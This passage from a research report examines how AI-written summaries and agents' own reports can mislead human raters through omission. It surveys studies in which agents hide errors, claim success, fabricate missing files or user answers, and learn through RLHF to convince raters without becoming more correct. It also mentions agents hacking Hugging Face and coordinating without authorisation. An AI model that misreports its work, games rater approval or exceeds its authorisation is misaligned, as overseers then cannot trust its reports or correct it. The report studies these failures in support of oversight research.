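| No problems | The rule | 0 | 0 |
| No problems | Silence means no problem | 100 | 70 |

The last two rows go beyond Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. A writer who hides every problem gets no approvals from a rater who knows he does this, because a clean report then carries no information and she keeps her original 30%. But if she assumes that a problem would have been mentioned, she approves everything. A writer therefore has to know which kind of rater he has to get the most approvals.

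The selective rule in the second row makes the reports useless to the rater. Without them, she would reject everything and be right 70% of the time. With them, of every 100 behaviours, she approves 30 correctly and 30 wrongly and rejects 40 correctly, so she is still right 70% of the time. All her mistakes are approvals, so a developer who double-checked only the rejected behaviours would find no errors. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that when the reader does what the sender least wants, she is certain to be right.

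Their model assumes that the sender can't conceal a result once he has it, but a writer can still leave things out by choosing what to look for. Suppose that four in seven unacceptable behaviours damage the client's files and the rest involve trespassing on other people's property. A report form with a box for damaged files and no box for trespassing would implement the best selective rule exactly, and whoever filled it in would be honest. An AI summariser with fixed instructions could work similarly, since it applies much the same policy to every case, though raters may not know what that policy is.

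### When the rater sees only part of what happened

In these models, somebody chooses what to reveal. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that training can have a similar effect without anyone making that choice, if raters see only part of what an agent does. The agent sees the full state of its environment, while the rater sees observations such as a log file. She forms a belief about what happened from these observations and compares trajectories by how good she expects them to be under that belief. Standard RLHF treats her answers as judgments of what actually happened. With enough labels, it therefore learns how good each trajectory *looks* to her, and the agent learns to do what looks best.

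Let *J* be the average true value of what an agent does, and *J*obs its average value in the rater's eyes. Lang and colleagues split the gap between them in two. *E*⁺ is the average amount by which she overestimates the agent's trajectories, counting zero when she doesn't, and *E*⁻ is the average amount by which she underestimates them. It follows that

*J*obs − *J* = *E*⁺ − *E*⁻.

They then define two failures by comparing an agent with a reference agent, for which they use the truly best one:

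- **Deceptive inflation:** *E*⁺ is higher than for the reference agent, and so is *J*obs. The agent looks better, and the rater overestimates it more.
- **Overjustification:** *E*⁻ is lower than for the reference agent, and so is *J*. The rater underestimates the agent less, but at the expense of the real task.

Overjustification is a less familiar fault, because the agent gives the rater accurate information. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

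Their main theorem is that if training on partial observations produces an agent that isn't truly the best, and the truly best agent doesn't look best to the rater, the trained agent must show at least one of these failures. The trained agent has a higher *J*obs and a lower *J* than the best agent, so the left side of the equation is larger. The right side can be larger only if *E*⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or *E*⁻ is lower, which is overjustification. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations and that the developer has unlimited labels, and it doesn't give the size of the failure.

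In one example, an agent has to install graphics software called CUDA. It can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with a command that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, skipping it is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because nobody knows to repair it. The installation works half the time. Attempting it normally is then worth 0.5 on average, and attempting it with errors hidden is worth 0, so the normal attempt is best. But when the rater sees a log that doesn't mention CUDA, she thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the agent skipped the installation. She therefore values the log of a hidden failure at −1.2 instead of −6, which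 makes hiding errors appear to be worth (6 − 1.2)/2, or 2.4. RLHF will then train the agent to hide errors, and would stop doing so only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

Her 20% may have been a reasonable guess before training. Once the agent has learned to hide errors, every empty log it produces conceals a failure, and she can't learn this from the logs. Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, since *J*obs would then equal *J*. This is consistent with the prosecutor's success against a fully informed judge. Selective reporting can't raise a perfectly rational reader's *average estimate*, but it can raise the number of times she says yes, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close she was to saying no.

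Lang and colleagues also ran small simulations with an artificial rater. In the CUDA example, the agent switched from hiding errors to ordinary logging exactly where their theory predicted. Giving the learning algorithm information about what the rater could see helped in most cases but not all. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent used the command that discards errors, so the algorithm can't learn from the labels how much the rater minds the command itself. No amount of extra data would fix this, as with the effect of wording in a label.

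Lang and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024), who gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers. People accepted wrong answers more often after the model was trained with RLHF, although it had hardly improved at the tasks. Omission was only one of the ways these models misled people. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that even an assistant that shares its user's goals must sometimes interfere with what the user sees, so hiding something doesn't by itself show a bad aim. The approach in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) no longer requires knowing a rater's exact beliefs, only a model broad enough to include them.

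The 2024 analysis assumes that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the environment. It therefore doesn't cover agents that write the rater a summary of their own work, as many now do.

### How people respond to what they aren't told

People often mislead one another with true statements. For example, a seller whose car often fails to start might answer a question about the engine by saying that it started perfectly on a freezing morning last week. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) call this *paltering* and distinguish it from lying and from passively leaving something out. Across two pilot studies and six experiments, they found that paltering is common in negotiations and that many negotiators prefer it to lying. Negotiators who paltered were likely to get more out of a deal than those who told the truth, but they also ran a greater risk of reaching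 no deal and damaging their reputation.

People who paltered pointed out that they had told the truth, but their targets felt misled, especially if the targets had asked a direct question. A misled negotiator may find out later, for example when a buyer tries to start the car, but a rater seldom does, so a misleading account is unlikely to harm the writer's reputation.

Readers may accept an account even when they can see that it has gaps. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, gave 148 of their colleagues at IBM AI-written biographies of little-known people. On average, 43% of the facts in the original texts were wrong. Some participants read the original text, and others read a version with dots in brackets in place of the wrong facts. Other groups saw the right or wrong facts highlighted, or read vaguer statements in place of the wrong ones.

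| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Unchanged | Wrong facts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI | 3.22 | 3.87 |
| Correctness of the answer | 3.15 | 3.77 |
| Completeness of the answer | 3.45 | 3.07 |

Removing false statements raised trust, which was justified because the remaining text was more accurate. The experiment therefore doesn't show that omission misled anybody. It is more informative about how readers respond to visible gaps. Participants who saw the marked gaps were about as likely to open the linked Wikipedia page (59%) as those who read the unchanged text (58%). They also didn't rate the answers as significantly less complete, although with about 30 people per group, the study could have missed a real difference. If readers react this little to marked gaps, they are unlikely to react more to gaps they can't see. But these participants may have guessed that the missing material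 was unreliable. Do and Geyer didn't test what happens when a writer removes true but unwelcome facts.

### Caveats lost by accident

A summariser with no motive to mislead can still slant a text by what it leaves out. Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models stated results more broadly than the originals, even when told to be accurate. For example, a summary might turn "the drug lowered blood pressure in the men we studied" into "the drug lowers blood pressure", which omits who was studied. Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases.

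Peters and Chin-Yee directly compared summaries written by models and by humans, and report that the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely to contain broad generalisations. That figure is an odds ratio (4.85), which overstates the difference in likelihood when the event is common. If 10% of human summaries overgeneralised, the models' rate would be about 35%, or three and a half times as high. The models date from early 2025 or before, but the newer ones tended to do worse, so age alone is a poor reason to dismiss the result.

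Models probably drop these caveats because short, general sentences make better-looking summaries, not to get a particular reaction from readers. But if summaries of an agent's behaviour usually lose the same kind of qualification, such as "in the three cases we checked", raters will still be too confident in the same direction each time.

Shi and colleagues distinguish *behavioural* deception, a side effect of training, from *strategic* deception, which serves an objective. To call an output strategic, they require evidence that the system has an objective, represents misleading the reader as a way to advance it, and chose the output for that reason. The text alone is not enough to establish this. In their example, a model tells a user there is strong clinical evidence for a supplement. The model might lack accurate information, have learned to agree with users, or be trying to keep this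 user engaged.

The agent that hides installation errors is hard to classify. Training rewarded it for producing logs that raters misread, so the omission is tailored to raters, but the agent need not have any concept of what a rater is. Under Shi and colleagues' definition, the behaviour would count as strategic only if there were evidence that the agent had such a concept.

The cause of an omission doesn't affect the label, but it helps predict what happens when conditions change. If a summariser drops caveats because it tends to write short sentences, it will presumably keep dropping them at the same rate after raters become more suspicious. A strategic writer would adapt, as the senders in the disclosure game seem to have done when they adjusted what they withheld to what they expected of receivers. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two by changing a system's incentives and checking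 whether its behaviour changes. For example, they could ask a model to summarise the same failed task twice, once when a favourable report would help it and once when nothing depended on the report. If the model drops a caveat only when a favourable report would help it, brevity is unlikely to be the reason.

### Finding what is missing

Omissions are harder for a reader to check for than false statements because she has no sentence to start from. For example, "The agent checked every link on the client's site and reported three that were broken" could describe a run in which the agent did nothing else, or one in which it also deleted a stranger's medical records. An honest writer and a selective one could both have written that sentence, so it gives her no reason to suspect that anything was left out.

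This also makes omission hard for researchers to measure. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks for deception by language models and found that all of them test for fabrication, but only 18% test for omission. To score an omission, the designer first has to specify what the model should have mentioned, which is often debatable.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) solve this in *What's Left Unsaid?*, a benchmark for which they collected 6,000 news previews, each a headline and a picture, along with the full articles. In one example, the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on people breaking the law, while the article stresses public concern that aggressive operations were affecting ordinary immigrants. Two language models wrote down what a reader would conclude from the preview and from the article, and judged whether the difference was misleading. The researchers kept only the cases where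 both models agreed. Human annotators confirmed more than 94% of the labels they checked.

Missing background or conditions caused 67% of the misleading cases. The previews usually kept to the article's topic but changed what the article seemed to imply, much as removing the sentence about permission changes the folder scenario.

Other models then checked the previews against the full articles. A model with 8 billion parameters caught 42% of the misleading previews, and a version with 235 billion caught 76%. After special training, the smaller model caught 88%, but it also flagged 16% of the harmless ones. Half of the benchmark's previews are misleading. If only one in ten were, about 62% of the trained model's warnings would be wrong. Real cases may also be harder than those in the benchmark, because the researchers removed previews on which their two labelling models disagreed.

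Knowing that a preview was misleading was often not enough for the models to fix it. When they received a correct explanation of what was missing and could rewrite the headlines freely, they fixed an average of 86%. When they had to find and explain the omission themselves, they fixed 41%. In a further test, Li and colleagues told a model only that the headline was misleading, and it fixed 17%. A warning that "this summary may leave out important information" might help a rater just as little.

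The benchmark tests models, so it can't show how many human readers would be misled or would notice. But most people don't do what the models did. Li and colleagues cite research finding that people share more than 75% of news links on social media without clicking on them first.

A developer who can't see the sources can sometimes detect selective omission by looking at many summaries. Suppose she knows that 30% of an agent's runs involve a problem. If 20 summaries in a row mention none, some problems were probably left out, because there is less than a one in a thousand chance that 20 independent runs would all be free of problems. But she still wouldn't know which summaries omitted them. She also has to know how common problems are, which is often what she wanted to learn from the summaries.

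## How well do people check a long agent run through a summary?

People miss many of an agent's mistakes when they check its work, and they are often confident that nothing is wrong. In two recent experiments, participants failed to catch 46% and 61% of faulty results, even though they could read the full record or the code as well as the summary. Both experiments were small, and their tasks were much shorter than the runs for which raters most depend on summaries.

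### Why raters depend on summaries

A rater can read a whole run only if it is fairly short. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, had people grade runs in which an agent tried to break into a practice computer. No run had more than 60 steps, yet the first ones often took several hours each to grade, and practised graders still needed up to an hour per run. An agent on a long task can take thousands of steps, and at 60 steps an hour, grading a run of 3,000 steps would take 50 hours.

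The problem gets worse when many agents work at once. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and coordinated the attack on a message board that nobody had authorised. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to try to understand the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, says about 1,200 agents used the board. If all three had read for ten hours on each of the six days, together they would have had nine minutes per agent.

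Agents usually end a task by telling the user what they did, so the summary often comes from the agent being judged. The rater then sees only part of what happened, as in the theory of partial observation, and the agent has chosen which part.

Even an agent with no reason to hide anything may leave out what the rater needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. The mistake that led to the failure typically came about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent that overlooked this evidence while working will probably not mention it in its summary. These figures are rough because a language model read the runs, and the researchers excluded those of more than 200,000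 characters as too long to read in one pass.

### Agents' reports of their own work

Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. These reports were true in a sense, but anyone who read only them would have thought Turner was slow to answer.

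Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested how often agents hide a failure. They call it *upward deception* when the final report makes a task look more successful than the trajectory shows it to be. In symbols, if Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *g* is the goal, *R* the report and *τ* the trajectory, then upward deception means

Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*).

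This definition covers both the behavioural and the strategic deception described earlier, because it only compares the report with the record.

The researchers gave 11 agents 200 tasks, each with a built-in obstacle. For example, an agent might have to answer a question from a file when its file-reading tool was broken. The table shows how often agents gave an answer or claimed success without disclosing the problem.

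| Obstacle | Average | Lowest and highest agent |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | 63% | 28% to 98% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | 76% | 55% to 90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | 54% | 3% to 90% |
| The agent has no tool for downloading the file | 72% | 30% to 98% |
| The file doesn't exist | 61% | 0% to 83% |

When the file didn't exist, agents wrote a fake version in 45% of the tasks without any hint that it was fake. A rater who checked the folder would have found a file with the right name.

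Part of the problem was that some tasks required agents to answer in a fixed format, such as one choice from a list. An agent that has to pick A, B or C may have nowhere to mention that it couldn't open a file. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the agents, the share of hidden failures fell from 88–95% to 48–73%.

Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problems also helped, but the same three agents still hid between 25% and 50% of failures. In a later presentation of the work, Guo and colleagues (2026) added a tool for reporting failure. The rate of hidden failures fell from 93% to 25% when the file reader was broken, but only from 98% to 88% when there was no download tool.

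The researchers made sure that every agent met a failure, so these rates measure how often an agent hides a failure once it has met one. The agents were models released in 2025 or earlier, and one of them, GPT-5, also judged the reports. GPT-5 always disclosed that a file didn't exist but hid a broken file reader in 63% of cases, so good behaviour in one situation was a poor predictor of behaviour in another.

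In ordinary use, seriously misleading reports seem to be much rarer. An analysis of 8,600 real coding sessions looked for *overselling*, meaning reports that would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better tested than the record supports. Cases counted as severe if they had serious consequences or the agent's conduct was blatant. Of the sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, 1.8% contained severe overselling. In one case, an agent's tool for asking the user questions returned a blank 16 times. Each time, the agent invented an answer and saved it as the user's decision.

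Language models did the judging in this analysis too, and the researchers found omissions harder to detect than false claims. The true rate of misleading reports may therefore be higher than 1.8%.

A misleading final answer may not come from an agent. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs by one system and found that in 26 of them, a content filter had stopped the agent in charge and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human labellers had recorded which agent was responsible for each failure, and for most of these 26 runs they named an agent other than the one the filter had stopped. They had no way to record in their labels that the software had produced the answer.

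### The same run summarised by different models

A developer can ask a separate model to write the summary, but then the label depends on which model she chooses. Al-Kaswan and colleagues graded many attempted break-ins against lists of checkpoints, such as finding a password or getting access to the target computer. The logs were often too long to grade directly, so one language model summarised each log and another marked the checkpoints from the summary. The researchers then compared the results with grades that people had given using the logs.

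They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two graders each pass half of the checkpoints, they would be expected to agree on 50% of them by chance, so a kappa of 0.72 would mean that they agreed on 86%, and a kappa of −0.33 that they agreed on about 34%. The human graders had an average kappa of 0.78 with one another. The table shows the average kappa between the human graders and each pair of models.

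| Model that wrote the summary | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Judged by Grok 4.1 Fast | Judged by GPT 4.1 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| GPT 4.1 Nano | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.26 | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.11 |

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 read Gemini's summaries, it agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with one another, but when it read Grok's, its agreement was worse than chance. Grok also judged well from Gemini's summaries but did worst of all with its own. So the low scores in the last row seem to come from the summaries rather than the judges.

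Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that a weak summary can erase or distort the technical evidence. But missing evidence alone wouldn't explain the negative scores, because a judge that found no evidence of progress and marked every checkpoint as failed would have a kappa of exactly 0. A score below 0 means that the judges agreed with the humans less often than expected by chance, as they would if a summary credited an agent with the wrong steps. A fault in how the researchers processed these summaries could have had the same effect.

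Only models graded from summaries in this study, so it doesn't measure how well people would have done. But a person who sees only the summary has the same evidence as the judging model, and she can't recover a step that the summariser dropped, however careful she is. She has an advantage only if she notices something odd in the summary and can open the log. If a developer changed summarisers halfway through collecting labels, an agent's ratings could therefore change even though its behaviour hadn't.

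A separate summariser isn't fully independent of the agent either. In this study, the agents wrote down their thoughts and plans every five steps, and the summariser received these notes with the rest of the log. If an agent was wrong about its own progress, the summariser could repeat the mistake.

### Checking a computer-use agent

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied how people check Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its display shows the plan, every action, a short summary of each group of actions, screenshots and a final answer. The researchers ran three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company.

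At first, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could correct the agent as it worked. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none found the correct answer.

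In another task, adding a pizza to an online order, only one of nine attempts went wrong. In that attempt, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the log, which listed three items as added to the cart, although the cart in the browser held only two.

The ten wrong answers don't measure how well people read summaries, because the agent may have been unable to do the task and the participants had two others to watch. But some of the mistakes would be hard to find in any list of the agent's actions. The aquarium's website required visitors to tick a box for the lower price offered to Washington State residents. The agent left the box unticked, assuming the family lived outside the state, and only two participants noticed. On the website of a children's museum, which showed all its prices on one page, the agent assumed the family lived in the state.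 In both cases it apparently did what was easiest. The agent had raised the question of residency with one of the two participants who noticed, but when it makes such an assumption without treating it as a decision, a summary has no step to report.

The researchers then compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants had to decide whether the agent's result was correct, and they could still open the full record.

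| Summary | What it shows | Wrong results judged correctly | Average time, all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 9 of 23 (39%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short explanation of the answer, with links to screenshots | 12 of 23 (52%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 8.7 minutes |

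People who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. This may be why the flowchart did worst, since it shows the process most prominently. A sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out every step correctly. Others accepted a result because the summary came with supporting evidence, though they hadn't always looked at all of it.

The comparison is only weak evidence about which kind of summary is best. Each kind was used with different tasks, so the specification may have been paired with easier ones, and the best and worst kinds differed by six answers. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand, following the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed it as met. The summaries therefore contained the agent's errors, but not the new ones that a language model might have added.

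Participants liked the original full record least of the four displays, but those who ranked the displays for checking put it first on average. Given the choice, raters may well choose a version because it is easier to read, even though they trust it less.

### What twelve participants can show

For the last study, the researchers combined the checklist and assumptions with the full record and linked each item to the steps behind it. Twelve new participants judged four results with this interface and four with the original. Half the results were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

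| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when people accepted a right result | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as *Hedges' g*. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores, then reduced slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate it. For confidence in missed errors, dividing the difference of 1.18 points by the standard deviation of about 1.34 gives 0.88, which the correction lowers to 0.85. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect.

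People found errors faster with the new interface (*g* = −0.65), and their accuracy was about the same (*g* = 0.18). The 95% interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new interface could make people much better at checking or somewhat worse. The interval for the time saving also includes zero, and the saving was smaller across all answers (*g* = −0.29).

People caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right results that people had rejected with the original interface. If the answers were independent, the true rate of catching wrong results could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 72%.

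The rise in confidence when people missed an error is the most worrying result, but its interval, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero. The calculation also treats 22 answers as independent, although some came from the same person. If the effect is real, the green tick marks beside the requirements may have caused it, since they appeared even where the agent had wrongly recorded success.

With the original interface, people were 1.4 points less confident when they missed an error than when they accepted a correct result, so a developer could have sent low-confidence answers to a second rater. With the new interface, people were about equally confident in both cases, so she could no longer have used their confidence to choose which answers to recheck.

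Participants in the study were probably better at checking than raters would be in practice, because participants could use a web browser freely and many simply did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make this effort in everyday life.

Studies of this size are good for finding out how people go wrong, for example by trusting a log or a reasonable plan, but a developer can't use them to estimate what share of mistakes her raters will miss.

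### Checks that miss the defect

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a *silent defect*, an error that the automatic checks didn't detect. The researchers had told participants that passing these checks didn't prove the code correct. Participants could see the whole program, so the experiment didn't directly test summaries, but a message that all checks have passed works much like a very short summary.

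Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the average depends as much on the defects the researchers chose as on the participants. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

They hadn't just skipped the work of checking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far they got in each task:

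| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two defects by other routes. The most common failure was to check something that wasn't relevant to the defect. In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its own code, would not necessarily have exposed this. Testing a charge followed by a refund of the same amount would have, because the total should have been zero. In five cases, people had evidence of the defect on the screen and misread it.

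Asking raters how thoroughly they had checked was a better guide to whether they had caught the defect than asking how confident they were. People rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 on average when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The rating was useful mainly for comparing a person's tasks with one another, because some people rate themselves highly whatever they do. Average confidence was only slightly higher when people had fixed the defect. A developer also can't tell a useful check from a useless one by counting how much raters do. People did spend nearly twice as long on tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), but some of that time presumably went into fixing it.

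Participants who knew more about programming fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Expertise had offered little protection against framing or the order of cases, but an expert can know where to look for a hidden defect.

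Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects, compared with 28% before. They checked no more often, but their checks were better targeted and they recognised more of what they found. Their confidence hardly changed. Some of the improvement may have come from practice or from expecting a trap.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, though not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came right after one in which the automatic checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the size of the drop could easily be misleading.

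If attention does fade this quickly, the rarity of misleading reports is itself a problem. At the rate found in SWE-chat, about one session in 55 would involve severe overselling, and the reports on nearly all the others would give a rater no reason to keep checking.

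## When does AI help with preference queries become a weakness in oversight?

AI help becomes a weakness when an AI controls what raters see, the raters don't check it against anything else, and their labels are then used to train that AI or a related one. All three conditions already occur in AI development, although each of the best-documented projects lacks at least one. There is good evidence that AI-written text can be slanted by accident. The evidence that training slants text towards whatever raters approve is disputed, and there seems to be no published case of a model deliberately slanting queries to influence its own training.

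### The argument in four premises

Oversight is people's ability to notice and correct what an AI system does. The argument that AI-written queries can weaken it has four premises:

1. An AI chooses the cases, writes the scenarios or summarises the evidence.
2. Raters can't cheaply check its work, or could but don't.
3. The AI's choices lean the same way across many queries.
4. The labels shape that AI or a related one.

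If all four hold, training can move an AI towards values that came from an AI's descriptions, while the developer believes those values came from people.

AI help can weaken oversight even if the AI only chooses the cases, because that choice determines which of the raters' values a developer learns about. Checking a query against its source takes a lot of work when the source is thousands of steps long, and is impossible when the scenario is invented and has no source. If the AI's choices don't lean in any one direction, they mostly add noise. If the developer uses the labels only in a report, a slanted query makes that one report misleading. The problem can reinforce itself only when the labels affect whatever writes the next queries.

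### How far current practice meets the premises

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who each ranked four chatbot responses to as many as 20 prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. *CoVal*, a later account by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), shows that much of the material came from models. The prompts were synthetic. For each prompt, a model produced different views of the ideal answer, and a model then wrote responses to match them. Participants also rated six criteria prepared in advance, such as whether a response should cite data, and could add their own. Language models then helped to remove unclear criteria and merge the rest.

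One of the scoring rules favors whoever prepares the criteria. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Participants could add their own criteria, but nobody else saw or rated them. A prepared criterion with 16 ratings therefore counts twice as much as a participant's criterion with the same average rating.

The survey led OpenAI to change the Model Spec. In one method, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that made another model's rankings agree better with people's, but staff reviewed the proposals and rejected some. Participants also read the full prompts and responses rather than summaries. However, they couldn't check the choice of cases, and OpenAI acknowledges that its pre-selected prompts "shaped the feedback". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such surveys as a way to "help keep humanity in control"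 of AI behaviour, which makes it more important who or what writes the questions.

In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), the researchers wanted to know whether an automated judge could recognise sexist, racist or religious bias in chatbot answers. Many answers were a page long, so a language model summarised them, and the human raters judged only the summaries. The researchers carefully tested and refined the summariser's instructions, but if it had softened a biased remark, the raters couldn't have known. The survey's attention check, a pair of identical summaries, could detect only careless raters. The project doesn't meet the last premise, because the researchers used the labels to test a judge, not to train a model.

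Giving raters the source doesn't guarantee that they will judge independently. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label the themes in excerpts (under 600 characters on average) from community conversations. Some people saw labels suggested by a language model next to each excerpt. They often adopted the suggestions, enough to change the overall distribution of labels significantly, and in most comparisons they felt more confident. They weren't faster, and they failed simple comprehension checks no more often than others, so inattention doesn't seem to explain the change. Language models scored better when graded against these labels than against labels from people who had worked alone.

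Developers expect to rely more on such help. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), proposes showing raters critiques written by a model. It warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. The talk *Scalable Oversight* describes an AI assistant that researches factual claims and writes a report for raters. The tests deliberately use raters who are worse at fact-checking than the assistant, to imitate a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Such raters will find it hard to check the assistant's report.

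### A habit of style

A model can slant a query without being rewarded for it or aiming to. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 10,000 AI-written product descriptions on eBay, which found gender stereotypes and assumptions that excluded some people. The sellers presumably wanted only descriptions. Summarisers can introduce the same kind of unintended slant when they drop caveats or change a review's tone.

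This route has the most evidence, but the direction of the slant is hard to predict. Some summarisers make reviews sound worse and others seem to make them sound better, so a developer would have to measure how her own summariser slants her own material.

### A slant that raters reward

Training can also teach a model to favour one answer if its reward depends on what raters think after reading its text. This is the case when an agent reports on its own work and a rater scores the result. A summariser that nobody retrains can't acquire a slant this way.

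Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two small language models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained two versions of the first model, one using a reward model fitted to judgments of similar arguments and the other using a reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences. Thirty-five people had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers was right, with the story in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The table shows how RLHF changed both groups' judgments.

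| Task | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before training. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't trying less hard. Those programs were harder to read but often passed the few tests people wrote for them. In the story task, the trained model invented more believable evidence, quoted selectively and contradicted itself less.

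Later work casts doubt on how much of this effect would arise from ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models in the original experiment had never seen the stories. The answering model had seen only a short opening passage, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to work out the answer. Because the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, its best way to earn reward was to give convincing answers.

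Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They retested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human judgments. Even when the stories were cut short, the newer model's accuracy no longer fell as reward rose, so the missing text may not be the whole explanation. Wen's team replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation.

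This criticism makes the experiment a poor guide to ordinary RLHF. But its flawed setup closely resembles labelling from summaries, where the judge doesn't see the source either. An agent summarising its own run usually knows what happened, though, while the model in the experiment usually lacked the facts. Neither team tested the case that matters most for summaries, in which the writer has the facts and the judge doesn't.

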